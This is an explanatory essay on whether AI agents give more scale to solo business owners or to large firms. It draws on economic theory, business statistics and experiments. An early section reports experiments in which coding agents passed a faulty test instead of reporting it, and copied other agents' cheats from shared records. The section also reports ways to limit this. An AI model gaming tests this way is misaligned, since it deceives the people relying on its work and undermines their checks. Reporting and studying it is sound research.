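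Adding checkers helps only if they miss different failures. Two agents that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1% if they erred independently. But if both run on the same model and that model always misses a particular 5% of failures, the pair will miss at least 5%, and so will a hundred copies. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots produce false confidence.

Agents can also influence each other's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so an honest solution would always fail it. They were told not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

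When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Some agents also cheated without a bad example to follow. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated without reading that sentence.

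Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that later saw these cheats in the record still cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". No honest method could pass the faulty test, but the rejected code showed the agents how to pass it.

Warnings from an honest teammate worked better when they came early. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already recorded as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

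Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

These results probably overstate how often cheating would spread through a business. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task had a test that an honest agent could not pass. About 80% of the agents also ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In another team's study, an earlier Claude model had copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so knowing who developed a model is not a reliable way to predict whether it will copy cheats.

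The reviewer's success is encouraging because it ran on the same model as the agents that cheated. A model that breaks a rule can still recognise when other agents break it, at least when the rule is clear and the evidence is in the code. Agents have done worse at judging quality. For example, the AI judge in the Center for AI Safety's freelance test was too lenient. A checking agent is therefore more useful for making sure that adverts don't promise free delivery than for judging whether they are good.

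The owner could limit the spread of bad habits by controlling what her agents see. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot read, and making sure that warnings arrive before the work is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this. Starting a new agent for each job may be another safeguard. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents with no such history.

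### Work that is cheap to check

Some work takes a long time to do but hardly any time to check. If an agent writes a program to calculate postage, the owner can run it on a thousand old parcels whose postage she already knows. The test takes seconds, however long the agent spent on the program. She should hide some of the parcels from the agent, because it could write a program that stores the right answers for the parcels it has seen, much as the cheating agents did in Vaid's experiments.

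A machine-checked proof gives a stronger guarantee than tests because it can cover every possible customer order, not only the cases someone thought to include. The proof is in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust the agent that found it or follow its reasoning. A person still has to confirm that the proven statement is the right one, since a proof that no refund exceeds the price paid doesn't show that the right customers got refunds.

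Few jobs in a teapot shop suit a formal proof, but a program can check many of them by comparing payments with invoices, parcels with orders and stock with sales. If such programs can check 90% of the owner's jobs without taking any of her time, and the other 10% still take her ten minutes each to check, the average v falls from 0.02 to 0.002. With agents that are right 95% of the time, she can then handle about 143 jobs a day instead of 40.

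Sorting out failures then takes up most of her day, so more reliable agents become valuable again. Raising their success rate to 99% would let her handle about 333 jobs a day, whereas the same improvement added only eight when she had to check everything herself. She would still have to check some jobs herself, including the adverts, the glazes and the replies to angry customers.

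## Whether cheaper coordination favours individuals or large firms

Agents may let the owner of the teapot shop handle hundreds of jobs a day, but her largest competitors can rent the same agents. By Coase's reasoning, the outcome depends on whether agents reduce the cost of buying from other companies by more than the cost of managing work internally. Cheaper ways to find suppliers and agree terms would let a tiny company buy nearly everything it needs and give a large one less reason to keep work in-house, while a lower cost of running a thousand branches would let large companies grow.

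### One job, made or bought

Suppose a homeware retailer needs photographs of a new range. Its own staff can take them for $60, plus $20 for internal coordination. A specialist studio charges $55, but finding the studio, agreeing terms and checking the work cost another $35. The retailer therefore uses its own staff, for a total of $80 rather than $90.

| Situation | Cost in-house | Cost of buying | Cheaper option |
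|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 60 + 20 = 80 | 55 + 35 = 90 | In-house |
| Agents cut transaction costs to 10 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 55 + 10 = 65 | Buying |
| Agents also cut internal coordination to 3 | 60 + 3 = 63 | 55 + 10 = 65 | In-house |

After both changes, the retailer still does the same work in-house, but more cheaply. Someone who considered only the fall in transaction costs would have expected it to close its photography department.

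With these figures, buying is cheaper whenever transaction costs are less than $5 above the cost of internal coordination, because the studio does the photography itself for $5 less. If agents cut both coordination and transaction costs by the same percentage, buying becomes cheaper once that cut exceeds two-thirds. By then, photography makes up most of the remaining cost.

A win for the studio doesn't necessarily benefit individuals, because the studio could be one photographer or a chain with 500 employees. The comparison shows whether the retailer will do less itself, but not whether an individual or a large firm will get the work.

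### Why agents could favour smaller units

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that transaction costs consist mostly of work that agents could do very cheaply. They expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. Their argument favours smaller firms if firms' internal costs fall less than transaction costs.

An agent can ask fifty suppliers for quotes at once, read every review and keep looking long after a person would have settled. It can also bargain for longer, because it is limited mainly by computing power, whereas people tend to end negotiations early to save time. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents starting in January 2026 to negotiate the rent on a house for the summer of 2027.

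Agents could also reduce the disadvantage of people who rarely make a particular kind of deal. The teapot shop's owner signs a lease perhaps once in five years, with a landlord who signs one every week. An agent that draws on experience from many leases would help her more than it would help the retailer, which already has a property department. Some jobs would also become worth doing for the first time, such as investigating a dozen cracked teapots a month.

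How useful an agent is depends on how well it knows what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues note that it is easier to represent someone selling a house, who mainly cares about price and speed, than someone buying one, who may care about dozens of things. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited pool of other stand-ins for a good match, but each represents its person slightly wrongly. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves than by relying on the stand-ins. An agent should therefore be more useful for buying standard products, such as cardboard boxes, than for choosing a designer.

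### How trading could become expensive again

Messages that take little effort to send can also overwhelm the people who receive them. Job applicants who use AI to write tailored cover letters may each be acting sensibly, but together they flood employers and make good candidates harder to pick out. Similarly, a pottery kiln operator who gets ten requests for quotes a week and spends 15 minutes on each needs two and a half hours a week to answer them. If agents send twenty times as many requests, the operator needs fifty hours.

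The kiln could have its own agent read the requests. But a request used to show that someone cared enough to write it, and a message that takes no effort to send no longer does. The kiln may then answer only shops it knows, which favours the big retailer. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some cost, for example by charging for each post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge agents for access. The retailer can spread such fees over a much larger order than the teapot shop can.

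In the photography example, buying costs $65, compared with the original in-house cost of $80. Buying loses that advantage if fees and unanswered messages push transaction costs from $10 back above $25. If the retailer has also cut its internal coordination costs to $3, buying is cheaper only while transaction costs stay below $8.

Sellers may also respond to better comparison shopping by making prices harder to compare. A kiln could advertise a low price per teapot and add packing and handling charges at checkout. Price differences between sellers have largely persisted online, though many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate them. Agents may even increase those differences by matching customers more closely to products that suit them, since a customer who has found the right teapot is less likely to leave over a few dollars.

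Who benefits also depends heavily on who runs the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A marketplace's own agent may work better there because it has more data, but it can steer customers towards products that benefit the marketplace. The marketplace can also slow down or block outside agents. Andrey Fradkin, one of the paper's five authors, worked at Amazon when the paper appeared, though it presents its views as the authors' own.

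Rothschild argues in a published comment, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, that communication will become the main bottleneck once small businesses have their own data and computing power. Agents that talk to each other directly could make communication almost free. Platforms could prevent this, and keep customers locked in, by restricting which agents may talk to each other. Rothschild still expects customers to end up with their own agents, which will deal directly with businesses' agents.

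### Why agents could favour larger firms

Hadfield and Koh ask why one enormous firm doesn't produce everything. The usual answers are that people communicate slowly, struggle to put what they know into words and mostly prefer not to work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk. The internal costs that have limited the size of firms might then fall much further than the cost of using markets.

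Incentive problems would probably change rather than disappear, since agents in experiments have cheated on tasks and copied one another's cheating. But a chain can copy an agent's improvement to every branch, whereas an employee who discovers a better way to pack teapots can teach a few colleagues. The agents' work also produces data for further improvements. If each branch deals with 100 damaged parcels a year, a chain with 1,000 branches has 100,000 cases to learn from, while the teapot shop has roughly as many as one branch. The developer of the shop's agent could learn from all its customers, but then the shop's competitors would get the improvement too.

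Copying spreads mistakes just as efficiently. If 1,000 human branch managers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a safety notice, about ten will misread it. If one agent with the same error rate reads it for all of them, there is a 1% chance that every branch gets it wrong. Hadfield and Koh warn that such shared errors may not average out, either within a firm or between firms that use the same agent. They cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. A very large firm may therefore keep some variety among its agents, even though it would lose some of the benefits of copying.

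Agents could also widen the range of businesses that one firm runs. Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, modelled the rise of internet conglomerates. Each firm in the model has scarce capabilities that make it competitive in various markets. Firms can merge, split or acquire unused capabilities, and an industry is stable when none of these moves would be profitable. As markets come to value more of the same capabilities, the limits on the size of the largest firm rise abruptly.

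A gradual change can suddenly give many firms a reason to merge. Suppose keeping two capabilities in one firm costs $10 million a year and earns an extra $4 million in each market that needs both. A merger would lose $2 million a year with two such markets but gain $2 million with three, so the third market would make merging worthwhile for every pair of firms in that position at the same time. If the cost of coordination fell to $7 million, merging would be profitable with only two markets.

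Hadfield and Koh apply the argument to AI; Andrew Koh co-wrote both papers. They suggest that agents could trigger the jump by making it cheaper for one firm to hold unrelated capabilities and by making skills from one industry useful in another. A few broad firms would then replace many specialised ones. They add that large firms do not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not always harm consumers.

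### Who holds the useful knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, also expect larger firms, but their argument is about who holds knowledge. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge they needed, because so much of it concerns a particular time and place. A café manager, for instance, knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If only the manager knows this, it makes sense for the manager to own the ovens too, because an owner can keep the benefit of learning local tastes even after falling out with headquarters, and so has more reason to learn them.

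AI weakens this argument if it can record what the manager knows and send it to headquarters. For two branches, central ownership is then sure to be better when

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both branches together, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins when joint direction makes the effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It can also win below that level if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

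Headquarters must also be able to process the information. With N similar branches, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

With ten branches and the same α, λ must exceed about 2.5 to favour central control if headquarters can handle five branches, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. By letting headquarters handle more branches, AI can therefore favour central control even if the branches depend on each other no more than before.

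In the 1980s, software at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to promote and when to give out free samples. It left managers to "execute the plan – not to plan", as co-founder Debbi Fields put it. Most of the evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite comes from retail chains and older technology. It shows that headquarters can take over local decisions, but not how agents will affect the size of firms.

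They also identify situations in which local control would survive. People may handle rare cases better because data on such cases are scarce. Some decisions cannot wait for a distant computer, and laws may require a human to make others. Local knowledge can be especially valuable in turbulent periods.

Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that the knowledge could instead move outwards, from headquarters to the branches. In a franchise, much of the hard-to-explain expertise about marketing and supply chains sits at headquarters, while a manual already spells out many local decisions. A restaurant owner whose AI can forecast demand and manage stock may no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but they think central control still works better when the branches' decisions depend heavily on one another.

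Goldfarb replies that businesses can coordinate without common ownership. Amazon's marketplace and the online shop provider Shopify supply logistics, payments and data, while thousands of separate sellers make their own business decisions. This route depends on wide access to advanced AI and on several developers competing to provide it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present Altman's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company as an example of centralisation, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. One person would control everything in such a company, but how centralised the economy becomes depends on whether there are five of these companies or fifty thousand.

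Sellers who share a platform still need some protection from it. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models groups that split a fixed cost and let a leader make decisions for them. Members of larger groups each pay less, but the threat of leaving protects them less. If the cost is $100, one member's departure from a group of five raises the leader's share from $20 to $25. In a group of fifty, it raises the leader's share from $2 to about $2.04, so the leader loses little by exploiting a member who may then leave.

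In simulations with 30 AI agents, several competing groups repeatedly formed, grew, lost members their leaders had exploited, and formed again. These were voluntary groups rather than firms or marketplaces, but the result suggests why the teapot shop's owner would be safer with several platforms to choose from.

### Old contracts and office politics

In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) expects all these effects to arrive more slowly than the technology allows. A farmer in 1885 might have foreseen electric lights in the kitchen and a car to drive to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric water pumps, but many of them had not arrived thirty years later because they required new ploughs, trained mechanics, grain stores and rural power grids.

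Bryan applies this to a car maker that wants to buy a part from another company instead of making it. In theory, agents could write a contract covering far more situations than a human lawyer could. But the buying agent would need information from employees whose careers depend on its choice, and some might hide how useful the new part would be. Someone would also have to sign a 20,000-page contract that nobody can fully understand.

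These obstacles affect large and small businesses differently. The teapot shop has no departments competing for influence, so its owner can reorganise it in an afternoon. But she cannot make the kiln business accept messages or orders from her agent, whereas a large firm that makes its own parts can instruct its departments to work with agents. Chatterji and colleagues likewise argue that start-ups have no old routines to replace, but that large firms may have better access to computing power and closer relationships with AI developers.

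### Why the extra profit may not last

Even if agents favour small businesses, the businesses' owners may not get rich, because, as Chatterji and colleagues argue, competitors can use the same cheap AI.

Suppose the teapot shop's owner sells custom designs at $45 each. Each order used to cost her $40, and agents reduce this to $15, so her profit rises from $5 to $30. Other potters notice and rent similar agents. Competition pushes the price down to $20, and she is back to earning $5 per order. Her customers now save $25 on each design, the full amount by which agents reduced her costs.

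How much she gains depends on how long her competitors take to catch up. At 200 orders a month, the extra $25 per order is worth $5,000 a month. She makes an extra $30,000 if they need six months, but only $5,000 if they need one month, which would not cover a set-up cost of $10,000. Very fast copying could therefore stop her from starting the service, even though it would benefit customers.

Chatterji and colleagues expect firms to copy each other faster if agents can quickly build the organisational know-how that usually takes a company years to develop. AI might also uncover competitors' valuable ideas. They accept that firms able to adapt more cheaply than others could profit temporarily, but the lasting gains could go to whoever owns the inputs that remain scarce. For instance, if only a few companies supply the most capable AI, they can charge more for it and take part of the profit.

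Chatterji and colleagues do not model this argument about solo founders, which depends on almost everyone being able to use the very advanced AI they have in mind. Today's agents still need someone to choose worthwhile projects and judge the results, so an owner who does this unusually well may keep an advantage for years. The paper also raises the possibility that AI will produce more business ideas than people have the resources to pursue. If there are 10,000 profitable niches and only 1,000 people able to run a business in them, many owners will have no direct competitor.

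Competition lowers the price and removes the owner's extra profit, but she keeps her gain in absolute scale because she can still produce 200 custom designs a month.

### When each side would be right

Smaller businesses would gain ground if agents cut the cost of dealing with outsiders more than they cut the cost of managing people and agents inside a firm. For that to happen, suppliers and marketplaces would have to accept customers' own agents and be able to filter out junk requests without shutting out unfamiliar businesses. The work would also have to be easy to describe and check, as product photographs are. For individuals to benefit, a one-person supplier would have to be able to match a large supplier's price and quality.

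Large firms would gain an advantage over individuals where decisions depend heavily on one another, as when a retailer divides limited stock among a thousand shops. That advantage would be greater if firms kept what they learned from their own agents private, if AI could record most of what local managers know, and if the same skills were valuable in many industries. Restrictions on outside agents would also help large firms.

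Both sets of conditions could hold at once in different parts of the economy. The retailer might close its photography department and buy from hundreds of solo photographers, but also open more shops because agents make each one easier to run. The photographers would have more work, but they would earn unusually high profits only if they offered something that others with the same agents could not quickly copy.

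## What business statistics and experiments show

If agents help individuals more than they help large firms, more people should be starting businesses alone, and more of those businesses should succeed. Americans are filing many more applications for businesses that seem unlikely to hire anyone. The evidence on success is more uneven, and most of it concerns AI in general rather than agents.

### More applications without signs of hiring

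Employers in the United States need an employer identification number from the tax authorities. People without staff often apply for one too, for example to open a business bank account. The Census Bureau counts these applications every month and uses a statistical model to flag the businesses likely to hire within two years.

Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, subtracted business applications flagged as likely to lead to hiring from the total, which leaves mostly would-be solo businesses. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the remaining applications rose 26.8% in four sectors that use AI heavily (professional services, information, education and finance) and fell 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. Applications likely to lead to hiring fell 6.4% in the same four sectors over the same period.

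The two groups had moved together until the end of 2023, so the exposed sectors had not been growing faster all along. But Palagashvili calls the results descriptive rather than causal, because something else could have affected only one group. The comparison group has only two sectors, so a downturn in construction would be enough to widen the gap.

A monthly survey of about 60,000 households shows a smaller difference in the same direction. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Palagashvili reported that the number of self-employed people without employees rose 7.9% in the exposed sectors and fell 2.1% in the others. The gap between the groups is 10 percentage points for self-employed people, compared with 27 for applications. Presumably some applicants keep their jobs and run the new business on the side, and others never start.

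The contrast is sharper by occupation. Solo self-employment in the ten occupations most exposed to AI, which include accountants and economists, was 20% higher in 2025 than in 2022–2023, while it hardly changed in the ten least exposed, such as roofers. Among management analysts, whose work mostly resembles consulting, the share working alone rose from 5.6% to 7.0%. The other 93% still worked for someone else or had employees.

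Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) describes similar findings from Nasdaq's research institute, which also used the Census applications. One-person applications have risen more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from businesses likely to hire have stayed roughly flat. Nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from industries that use AI heavily.

Business applications do not clearly separate solo businesses from employers. Fortune (2026) reported Bank of America Institute figures showing that in January 2026 applications from likely employers were up 15.1% from a year earlier, while applications with explicit plans to hire were down 4.4%. The Census model evidently classifies many businesses as likely employers even though their owners have not stated plans to hire. Some solo owners will also hire later. According to Fed Small Business (2026), nearly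 a third of businesses without employees in a 2025 survey planned to add some within 12 months.

### Other reasons to register

Tax changes have pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses, which appears to explain some of Nasdaq's increase, according to Axios. If the owner of the teapot shop registered for this reason, the statistics would include one more business even though the shop hadn't changed. The tax changes are a weaker explanation for Palagashvili's result, because online sellers should mostly register as retailers, and retail is in neither of her groups.

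People may also register businesses that never operate, as happened in 2020, when small businesses needed little more than an identification number to qualify for loans from a pandemic programme. Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026), in *The age of the solopreneur*, argue that fraud does not explain the recent rise, since no comparable subsidy exists now. In their data from Stripe, an online payments company, businesses that joined in 2025 were about 30% more likely to take in $1 million within a year than those that joined in 2023.

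This is good evidence that some of the new businesses are real, but it reveals little about the rest. If the share reaching $1 million had risen from 1% to 1.3%, for example, the other 98.7% could still include more businesses that never made a sale. Stripe also cannot tell solo businesses from employers when they sign up, so the figure covers both. Palagashvili mentions a more direct check by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, which found that in past years applications without signs of hiring rose and fell with the later official count of businesses without employees. That count is published about three years late, so nobody can yet repeat the comparison for the period that matters most.

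Remote work could explain part of the increase because it made clients more comfortable hiring people they never meet. Steven Davis, the economist who interviewed Palagashvili, pointed out that the sectors most exposed to AI are often the ones where remote work grew, and she agreed. But remote work spread in 2020 and the two groups of sectors did not diverge until 2024, so its effect must have been long delayed or combined with something newer.

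Weak hiring is harder to rule out. An accountant who registers a consultancy while struggling to find a job would look the same in the statistics as one who left a good job because AI made working alone practical. Palagashvili told senators that household surveys cannot distinguish between the two. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. According to Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, Rembrand Koning, a professor at Harvard Business School, also attributes the increase in start-ups partly to longer job searches.

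AI might itself be making jobs scarce. If so, it would be causing people to work alone without increasing what they can do alone, and a rise in solo businesses would be poor evidence that individuals had gained scale.

### Comparing places and industries

Two research teams tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing places or industries that were better and worse prepared to use it. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used registration records for more than 12 million Chinese firms founded from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 cells of roughly five square kilometres and marked a cell as rich in AI skills if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. Then they compared cells within the same city before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

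Cells with AI skills gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells, which adds up to roughly 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in China. The whole increase came from small firms, defined by Cai and colleagues as having registered capital below 1 million yuan, while the number of new large firms fell. New firms also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and a larger share of founders were starting their first business.

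Comparing neighbouring cells removes the influence of anything that affects a whole city, such as a local subsidy. Cai and colleagues also repeated the test with patents unrelated to AI, and the effect largely vanished, so the result does not simply reflect inventive neighbourhoods. But the study infers AI use from old patents rather than observing it. The comparison would also count it as growth if someone who would have registered a firm elsewhere chose a street near an AI laboratory instead. A firm with little registered capital may still have several employees, so these are small firms rather than solo businesses.

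*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) ranked US industries by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for the tasks those industries involve. After ChatGPT's release, the higher-ranked industries had 20% more start-up formation than the lower-ranked ones. Employment in new firms in the higher-ranked industries rose 7%, and average earnings there rose 5%.

Bena and colleagues also provide the best evidence against the idea that poor job prospects push people into starting businesses. Founders in exposed industries had mostly left companies that were adding staff, and they did not seem to take a pay cut. These findings cover only founders whom the researchers could match to LinkedIn profiles, from about a third of the start-ups in a database of innovative companies. They probably leave out people who turned to freelance work, such as bookkeeping, after failing to find a job.

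The two American studies disagree about timing. Bena and colleagues find a significant effect from the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In Palagashvili's study, the two groups moved together throughout 2023. Both studies use Census application data, but they divide the economy differently, and Palagashvili counts only applications that show no signs of hiring. Both find an effect in the same direction, but it deserves some caution because its starting date shifts by a year depending on which industries are compared.

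### Smaller teams

Start-ups that use AI tend to have fewer employees, but they are still organisations. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied start-ups backed by venture capital or by the start-up programme Y Combinator. Those built around AI had 25% fewer employees (for example, six people instead of eight) than others founded at the same time in the same industry, and investors valued them about as highly.

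Much of the difference seems to come from what these companies sell. Kim and Koning conclude that building AI into the product is a main way start-ups do without large teams, more so than adding AI tools to existing work. These start-ups resemble Instagram in 2012, whose product also didn't need a large team.

Other estimates of the reduction are smaller or harder to attribute to AI. The payroll company Gusto reports in *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) that businesses founded in 2024 in industries suited to AI had about 6% fewer employees after a year than those founded in 2023. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* cites an analysis by the financial firm Citadel in which the median start-up at the earliest funding stage went from five employees to four in early 2023. The drop came one quarter after ChatGPT's release, when interest rates were also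 rising. Palagashvili cites a study of existing firms in which more than 95% of those using AI reported no change in their total staff.

### Who reaches the top

Registrations show how many people try to start a business. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) also looked at how well new products were received. They collected 160,143 launches from April 2020 to July 2025 on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and other digital products. The site lists each product's makers and ranks the day's launches by votes and other signs of interest.

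Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. Between 2022 and 2025, solo launches grew nearly 90% more than team launches. Solo makers gained the most ground in categories that teams used to dominate, such as financial technology and business software. Those products used to need several kinds of expertise, so this is some of the better evidence that AI widens the range of work one person can do.

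Teams' share of each day's ten highest-ranked products nevertheless rose from 50% before ChatGPT to 53% afterwards, and teams of five or more gained most. Their share of the top 30 rose from 38% to 40%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Teams' share of all products fell by two percentage points.

A top-ten list has only ten places a day, so it measures relative scale. Solo makers could be building far better products than in 2021 and still lose places to teams that had improved more. Votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a team of five can ask more friends for support than a solo maker can.

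The fall of two points is surprisingly small beside the growth in solo launches. If teams made 30% of launches and solo launches then grew 90% relative to team launches, the teams' share would fall to about 18%. One result compares 2025 with 2022 and the other averages 32 months on each side of ChatGPT's release, but this may not explain the whole difference. The finding that solo entry grew faster looks secure, but how much faster is less certain.

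People working alone seem to be trying more ideas without staying with them for longer, and many of the additional products were probably experiments. The share of solo launches with no update on the site within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%, more than twice the increase for teams. Almost all solo makers already launched once and stopped, so the higher rate adds only about 215 launches without an update each year. Solo products also became more unusual, measured by how rarely other products launched that day had the same combination of labels.

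### The typical founder and the top tenth

*Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that solo founders set up 63% of the standard American corporations created through Stripe Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up companies, in the second quarter of 2026, up to the time of writing. Some of these founders will have hired staff since. Stripe can see what happens after a company launches because it processes customers' payments. It also sells its services to new businesses, so its reports on solo founders are partly marketing.

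Among solo-founded companies, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue in the top tenth was 19% higher. The top tenth earned about 34 times as much as the median four years ago and 61 times as much in 2025. The yearly changes imply that the ratio was about 39 in 2024 (61 × 0.77 ÷ 1.19), so most of the increase came between 2024 and 2025.

The median can fall without anyone earning less. If five founders earn $200, $600, $1,000, $4,000 and $34,000, the median is $1,000. If two newcomers then join with $100 and $300, it becomes $600. Many new casual experiments like those on Product Hunt would have this effect, as would online sellers who registered for tax reasons.

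Revenue in the top tenth of solo founders rose 19%, which an influx of low earners cannot explain. Adding low earners makes the top tenth larger, so it would include founders who earn less, and its revenue would fall. The rise suggests that the best solo founders earned more, or that unusually strong founders had begun to work alone.

Teams started more slowly than solo founders but overtook them. After two years, the top tenth of companies with several founders earned 53% more than the top tenth of solo-founded ones, and Carey reports that the difference remained after accounting for investors' money. Among companies that had taken no outside investment, teams at the 99th percentile earned only 5% more than solo founders at the same percentile.

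The small gap at the top may be partly due to the exclusion of companies with investors. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* found that solo founders led 30% of the start-ups founded in 2024 but received 14.7% of the money raised, so the exclusion probably removes more of the strongest teams than of the strongest individuals. Companies with two years of revenue began in 2024 or earlier, before most of the improvement in agents, so the 53% may not hold for people starting now.

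Carey also compared the habits of the top tenth with those of typical solo founders. In their first month, the top tenth sold in ten countries on average, compared with three for typical founders. Nearly 30% of their customers came back the following month, compared with 8%. They were about twice as likely to sell a product that depends on AI, but this doesn't show whether they used AI to run the business. Returning customers are as much a result of a good product as a cause of success, so copying these habits might not help the teapot shop.

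### Million-dollar solo businesses and a change in counting

Thousands of people running businesses alone now have revenue of more than $1 million a year, according to Stripe figures in a *Wall Street Journal* story reported by Asia Business Daily. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with revenue of more than $10 million nearly tripled. The Peak reports that the million-dollar group more than doubled.

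These sums are customer payments, not profits, and the owners may be paying contractors from them. The number could also rise because Stripe itself gained customers, although Tedeschi and colleagues write that the share of solo businesses reaching high incomes has grown as well. Stripe cannot separate solo businesses from employers at sign-up, so it must identify them indirectly. Mistakes would matter most at this level, because companies with $10 million in sales and no employees are rare and a few misclassified employers could change the count considerably.

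Official statistics are also hard to use, because the Census Bureau changed its method for 2022. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* explains that the count of businesses without employees leaves out any business with receipts above a limit, because it is assumed to have employees. The limits differ by industry, since a restaurant is less likely than an investor to take in large sums without staff. The bureau set new limits for 2022, and Tedeschi and colleagues report that it systematically raised them after noticing solo owners with high revenue who did not seem to be hiring.

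Suppose the bureau had raised the limit for software businesses from $1 million to $3 million starting with the 2022 statistics. A programmer who had earned $2 million alone every year since 2019 would be missing from the solo statistics through 2021 and appear in 2022. Someone comparing those two years would see a new million-dollar solo business, although it had been earning that much since 2019.

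Comparing yearly totals could give a misleading picture of AI's effect. For 2020, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Nonemployer Business Data by Demographic Characteristics of Owners* reports 27.2 million businesses without employees and $1.3 trillion in receipts. The bureau's figures for 2022 are 29.8 million and $1.7 trillion. Receipts rose by about 31% while the number of businesses rose by about 10%. Inflation, the recovery from the pandemic and the new limits each explain some of this, but AI can explain almost none of it, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. The bureau advises against treating its yearly figures as a continuous series.

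The change does not affect Palagashvili's results, which come from applications and a household survey, or Stripe's comparison of 2023 with 2025. It shows that high-earning solo businesses existed before agents, in large enough numbers for statisticians to notice. The official count also includes some businesses that are not solo in the ordinary sense, such as companies that lease all their workers from another firm and so have no payroll of their own. The bureau has no reliable way to identify these companies.

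### An experiment with 515 start-ups

Registrations and sales figures cannot show what would have happened without AI. An experiment that randomly divides similar businesses into groups can give a better estimate. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports such an experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups from around the world.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a ten-week programme in which every start-up received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice.

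| Outcome | Start-ups that studied the cases, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The 18% is a relative increase. If 20% of the comparison group had gained paying customers, about 24% of the other group would have.

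The revenue gain went mostly to the most successful start-ups, at or above the 90th percentile. In an extreme hypothetical case, nine out of ten firms in each group earn $1,000, and the tenth earns $11,000 in one group and $29,000 in the other. The second group's total revenue is then 1.9 times the first's, although most of its firms gained nothing. The experiment's results were less lopsided, but a founder should not expect the case studies to double her sales.

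These start-ups earned more without wanting more staff, so each employee supported more revenue. But they did not want fewer staff either, even though they had found many more uses for AI. If agents were about to replace a start-up's employees, demand for staff would probably have fallen at least a little. Ten weeks may be too short for that, and founders who plan to grow quickly may want to hire regardless of what their tools can do.

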